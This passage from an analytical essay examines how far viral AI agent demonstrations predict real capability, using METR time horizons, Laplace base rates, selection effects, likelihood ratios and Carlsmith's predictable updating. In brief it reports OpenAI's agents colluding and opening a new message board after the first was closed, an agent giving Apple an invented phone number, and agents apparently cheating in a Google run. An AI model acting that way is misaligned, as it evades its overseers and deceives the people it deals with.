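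A steady trend on METR's tasks may reveal little about progress on other work. In its November update, METR found that models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because models are trained with reinforcement learning, which requires scoring each attempt, and a program can score code or a proof but not the choice of a research direction.

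Open-ended ability is improving, however. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's staff still could not use any of the evaluations that models designed, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had few tasks of this kind, so nobody can yet fit a reliable trend to them. Kapoor welcomed the new tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

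Epoch AI's tests on its own work show similarly mixed results. In February Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. In October *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models earned 65% of the marks on a wider set of the organisation's tasks. The two results don't give a growth rate because the tasks differed, and the best models' work still did not meet the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

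Naam makes the most forceful case against extrapolation, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that this data gives horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also calculates that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, implied horizons more than 100 times longer than the companies' own data showed. These figures deserve some caution, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could do. If a quarter of the tasks staff delegate at every length were impossible or hopelessly unclear, even a perfect agent could not reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it, since Epoch's employees also found the models' work lacking.

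At the other extreme, Redwood Research published a forecast that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it put the horizon at hours or days. A time horizon prediction therefore means little without a specified kind of task and success rate.

### What the measurements leave out

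Demonstrations were a poor guide to when capabilities would arrive, but some contained information that no trend line could have supplied. METR runs each agent separately, six times per task, which is a sensible way to measure one agent's ability but cannot show what hundreds of agents do when they find a shared place to write. OpenAI's agents assigned one another jobs and set up a new message board after the company closed the first. A longer time horizon makes such behaviour more dangerous, but nobody could have predicted the behaviour from the horizon. Moltbook was weak evidence that agents would collude, but it led several people to ask whether they would, months before the OpenAI case.

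New uses are also hard to detect from measured trends. AutoGPT performed badly on GAIA, but it showed how many people wanted to give a model a goal and let it run, which no benchmark of the time measured. ChaosGPT showed that one user would choose a destructive goal. Cursor's browser project revealed practical failures in large groups of agents, such as agents that failed to release a shared file or avoided difficult tasks. Developers needed to know about these failures regardless of the agents' measured time horizon.

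Public projects also help when the tests don't have enough hard tasks. The compiler and the browser were far larger than anything METR could score, so Cotra could learn things from them that she could not learn from the test behind her January forecast. But the same projects may have encouraged her to expect over 100 hours on METR's less precisely specified tasks, and the November measurements have not yet confirmed that.

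## How often such demonstrations were right, and how far to update on a new one

How far a forecaster like Cotra should update on a new demonstration depends on how often earlier ones were right, and on how likely the new one was to appear regardless of what the system could do. The twelve episodes give a rough idea of the first, and simple probability helps with the rest.

### Three base rates

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something turned out to be true, used as a starting estimate for a new case. With so few cases, the plain share can be absurdly confident. If nothing happened in four cases out of four, for example, it puts the chance of it ever happening at zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. If something happened in k cases out of n, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at

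(k + 1) / (n + 2)

According to Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, forecasters commonly use the rule to estimate base rates. *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, on LessWrong, explains it with billiard balls. Someone rolls one ball to mark a random point on a table, then rolls five more, and two of them stop to the left of the marker. The six balls leave seven gaps, three of them to the left of the marker. The next ball is equally likely to stop in any gap, so the chance that it stops on the left is 3/7, which the rule also gives for two cases out of five.

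The rule assumes that every underlying rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand. Given the results, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1 (*Laplace's Succession Rule*). The intervals below cover the middle 95% of that distribution.

The strict count includes only cases marked "yes" in the comparison table and uses the longest plausible value for any uncertain lead time. The generous count also includes cases marked "partly" and uses the shortest plausible value. For undisclosed help, the generous count adds cases where the makers had disclosed only some of the help.

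| What turned out to be true | Strict count | Estimate (95% interval) | Generous count | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The literal claim held when made | 4 of 12 | 36% (14–61%) | 8 of 12 | 64% (39–86%) |
| An independent check found undisclosed human help or borrowed work | 4 of 9 | 45% (19–74%) | 6 of 9 | 64% (35–88%) |
| The ability became real within one year | 1 of 9 | 18% (3–45%) | 4 of 9 | 45% (19–74%) |
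| … within two years | 1 of 7 | 22% (3–53%) | 3 of 7 | 44% (16–76%) |
| … within three years | 1 of 5 | 29% (4–64%) | 4 of 5 | 71% (36–96%) |

The intervals are very wide, and a different method would not narrow them much. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that statisticians recommend the Wilson interval, among others, for small samples. For four cases out of twelve, the Wilson interval also runs from 14 to 61%.

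Two of the literal claims that failed, about LaMDA and ChaosGPT, are debatable. Leaving both out raises the strict estimate only from 36% to 42%. The estimate depends far more on how the four half-true claims are counted.

Only nine episodes were independently checked, and the checks found hidden help in four of them (Devin, Manus, FastRender and Moltbook). Devin is the least clear of the four, since Cognition made the freelance job easier but did not do it. Without Devin, the estimate falls to 36%. FastRender's classification is also open to dispute. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) lists the human role as setup only, but Wilson Lin said he had changed the agents' instructions during the project. FastRender stays in the count either way because of the borrowed libraries.

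For the third base rate, an episode counts only if its whole window had passed by early December 2026. This excludes the three demonstrations from 2026, even though agents did organise themselves within four months of Moltbook. Including the quick successes of 2026 would make the rate too high, because a success can be scored on the day it happens but a failure only when the window closes.

LaMDA is the only strict success in each window, and it counts only if the ability being judged is fluent conversation. Without it, the strict estimates are 10%, 13% and 17%. The generous three-year count relies on cases that barely met the deadline, if they met it at all. For example, Generative Agents appeared in April 2023, and OpenAI's agents first wrote to the German wiki in late May 2026. The generous estimate is slightly lower for two years than for one because the two sets of cases differ. Manus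 counts as a success at one year but is not in the two-year set, because its two-year window is still open.

Eleven of the twelve abilities had become at least partly real by December 2026, if we set no earlier deadline and again count LaMDA for its conversation. A prediction that something will happen eventually is therefore of little use in a period like this one.

### Which way the biases push

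The twelve episodes are in the sample because they became famous. Bold claims spread more easily than careful ones, so literal claims probably hold more often in AI demonstrations generally than in this sample. Fame also attracts critics, who find hidden help that nobody would look for in an obscure project, so the second rate is too high for ordinary demonstrations. But critics can also miss help that leaves no trace, which makes the rate too low.

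Several biases make the third rate too high. People remember demonstrations that later seemed prophetic and forget clips that spread for a week and led nowhere. Anyone describing in hindsight the ability a demonstration appeared to show can choose a description that came true. All the episodes except Facebook's bots date from less than four years of unusually fast progress, so the rate would be too high for a slower period, though too low if progress speeds up further. The strict figures are probably the better guide to how soon an ability arrives.

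The cases are also not independent. AutoGPT, ChaosGPT and Generative Agents all used OpenAI models from the same few months, and three abilities count as real because of the same collusion between OpenAI's agents. This makes the intervals too narrow, though it doesn't bias the rates in a particular direction. If the twelve cases contain only as much information as six independent ones, the strict estimate for literal claims becomes 38%, with an interval from 10% to 71%.

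The choice of comparison cases can matter as much as the arithmetic. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* estimates the chance that Joe Biden, then 288 days into his presidency, would complete his term. Past presidential terms ran their full length 84% of the time, or 92% of the time if they had already lasted 288 days. Death rates for a man of his age implied an 85% chance.

For demonstrations, disclosure makes a much larger difference. The makers openly stated the help or borrowed parts in six of the twelve episodes, and the literal claim held in four of those. It held fully in none of the other six. Laplace's rule gives 63% for the first group and 13% for the second. Part of this gap comes from the coding, which counts a claim as "partly" true if it was true only with unmentioned help. Also, nobody could have chosen this split before seeing the results. Still, it is reasonable to start above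 36% when the makers fully disclose how they did it, and below 36% when their account is vague.

Base rates also leave out everything else people know. Laplace used his rule and 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Nobody who understands the solar system would estimate the odds that way. Likewise, a forecaster predicting when agents will be able to do a task should prefer a measured trend for that kind of task, if one exists, to a count of twelve famous cases.

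### How likely a striking clip was anyway

Suppose that one attempt in 50 with a mediocre agent looks spectacular, and that 200 people try it. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one looks spectacular is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

On average, four of the 200 will have something worth posting. A much better agent, which looks spectacular in one attempt out of five, is practically certain to produce a striking clip too. The existence of the clip therefore barely helps anyone tell the two agents apart. It would help a great deal if only one person had tried:

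| Number of attempts | Chance of a striking clip, mediocre agent | Chance of a striking clip, good agent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 4.9 |
| 50 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 98% | over 99.9% | 1.02 |

The clip could be identical in all four rows. Its value as evidence depends on how many attempts produced it, which viewers usually don't know.

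Real attempts are less varied than this calculation assumes, because people use the same model and copy each other's instructions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates the effect of such similarity when a company privately tests many versions of a model and enters only the best in a public ranking. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before its release. Under the paper's assumptions, choosing the best of 27 similar versions calls for the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones. If the 200 attempts above counted as only 50 unrelated ones, the chance of a striking clip from the mediocre agent would still be 64%.

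Their example also shows that selection can affect benchmark scores. Even if all of a version's answers count, the company can choose which version to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this for Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A score chosen from many private tests deserves some of the suspicion that people apply to a video.

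Selection is a smaller problem when the question is only whether a task is possible. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks, which measure average performance, can miss abilities that appear only with a large budget and some help past irrelevant obstacles. Such abilities may soon become common, so a single good run can be a useful early warning. The researchers had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had approved it. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing their findings, because spammers could use the same method.

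One success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates over many tries, or per dollar, wherever that is affordable. A genuine clip of an agent publishing an app is therefore a good reason for Apple to prepare for more submissions, but not for a business to hand its app over to an agent.

### Updating by likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio converts a starting estimate into a new one by a simple rule:

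odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone sees a clip of an agent doing a company's accounts and gives the maker's claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Nobody has checked the clip, and it would very probably exist even if the claim were false. An outside team then tries to repeat the result, with an 80% chance of success if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. These numbers are illustrative.

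| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 20% |
| Unchecked clip | about 1 | 20% |
| The outside team succeeds | 8 | 67% |
| The outside team fails | 0.22 | 5% |

A failed replication lowers the probability that a demonstration was right, but not to zero, because the outside team may have made a mistake.

Multiplying ratios works only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Ten posts of the same clip are one piece of evidence. If a viewer treated each post as separate weak evidence with a ratio of 1.5, the ratios would multiply to 58 and wrongly raise an estimate of 20% to 94%. Ten commentators who have watched the video but not used the system add little more.

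The ratio also depends on the question. If Carl Brown shows that Devin did not do what the client asked, that is strong evidence against Cognition's claim about that job. It is almost no evidence about whether agents will be able to do such jobs two years later, because a company could exaggerate whether or not the ability was close. People who dismissed a whole field after exposing one false claim concluded too much from a single case, as did people who believed in the field because of one good clip.

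### Expecting to be impressed later

In spring 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that demonstrations were changing his mind more than they should have. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls opening the Generative Agents paper, seeing the picture of the simulated town, and suddenly feeling more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that someone would build such a town. AutoGPT and ChaosGPT had a similar effect on his worries about AI. He had expected developments like these in the abstract, but part of him had not believed in them until he saw them.

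He illustrates the mistake with a forecast of catastrophe from AI. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should then be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If someone says 18% today because the model still seems remote, then jumps to 50% when it arrives, they failed to account for its arrival in their first estimate, even though they already expected it.

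A rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of their next update. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) repeats the common misunderstanding that they cannot. In Carlsmith's example, someone at 42% should expect to move up, because they have an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%. Only the probability-weighted average of those two outcomes has to equal today's estimate of 42%.

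The same reasoning applies to forecasts of what agents will be able to do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that agents will run small businesses unaided by 2030, but would raise that to 70% after a properly checked demonstration. The forecaster also sees a 60% chance of such a demonstration within a year. Even if the estimate fell to zero without one, the expected estimate a year from now would be 0.6 × 70%, or 42%. The forecaster should therefore say at least 42% now, or admit that the demonstration would not justify 70%.

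This argument also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. If an estimate p has a probability q of rising to x times its present value, then q·x·p cannot exceed p, so q cannot exceed 1/x. Nobody should think their estimate is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold. A sceptic who gives an ability a 1% chance should be at least 90% confident that no evidence will ever raise this to 10%.

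It is harder to judge how forecasters have actually changed their minds. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, in 2023 and 2024 most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates for human-level AI earlier, and in 2025 most moved them later. All of them who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The forecasters defined human-level AI differently, and one would expect a few reversals if the news was mixed.

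*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey in which experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted METR's longest time horizon at 80% success for the end of 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the two groups' median predictions were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Respondents had expected the horizon to slightly more than double in eight months, but it doubled in under three weeks. One surprise does not prove that they were inconsistent, but anyone who had thought such a model likely to appear soon should have predicted a longer horizon.

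One objection is that a future reaction may be wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane and should not raise their estimate in advance. He usually trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have more information. With viral demonstrations, this trust should depend on the evidence. Another astonishing clip is nearly certain to appear regardless of what agents can do, so a forecaster who expects to be astonished by one has no reason to change the estimate, either now or when it appears. An expected replication or measured result would justify the reaction.

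Carlsmith also warns against defending an old number to stay consistent. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. By his own rule, he should have thought such a change less than 50% likely. He suspects the first estimate was wrong, and thinks it better to say "oops" than to move slowly to a better one.

### Questions for a new demonstration

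In *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI* (2019), Marcus advised readers to ask what the system had actually done, how general and how robust the result was, whether they could try their own examples, which humans the system had supposedly beaten, and how far the result led towards genuine AI. These are still good questions about a system, but they don't cover how many attempts failed or what people did behind the scenes, which have often mattered most with agents.

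Google's claim in 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt shows why. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google added safeguards and reran the task after the agents apparently cheated in an earlier run, but it did not say how many attempts it had needed. It reported the cost, $916.92, but did not release the prompt, code or logs. Rabanser and colleagues still count the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for a very long time. That is fair because many other projects support the same conclusion, but the announcement alone would be weak evidence.

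Five questions would have changed how people read the earlier cases:

1. Who chose the run? Viewers who knew that Cognition had picked and trimmed Devin's freelance job would have seen an agent getting some unfamiliar software to work, not one that could earn a living on Upwork.

2. How many attempts failed? The AI Scientist's accepted workshop paper looks much less like a match for human researchers to someone who knows that reviewers rejected two others.

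3. What did people do? The Moltbook post about private channels would not have looked like agents organising themselves if readers had known that a person, or an owner's product, was behind it. A useful answer also separates kinds of help. Kapoor and colleagues stepped in five times while their agent published the app. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules, their own approval step or a software crash, and only one to the agent, which had lost track of its login details.

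4. Can outsiders inspect the output? FastRender looked like a working browser on video until people tried to build its code. Logs can matter as much as the product. Apple approved the app that Kapoor and colleagues' agent had made, and only the logs revealed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number.

5. Who has repeated it, and with what? Once Boaz Barak had got similar answers from GPT-3, Lemoine's transcript was no longer evidence of anything special about LaMDA. With FastRender, repetition instead strengthened part of the claim, because one programmer and one agent built a simple browser without the borrowed libraries.
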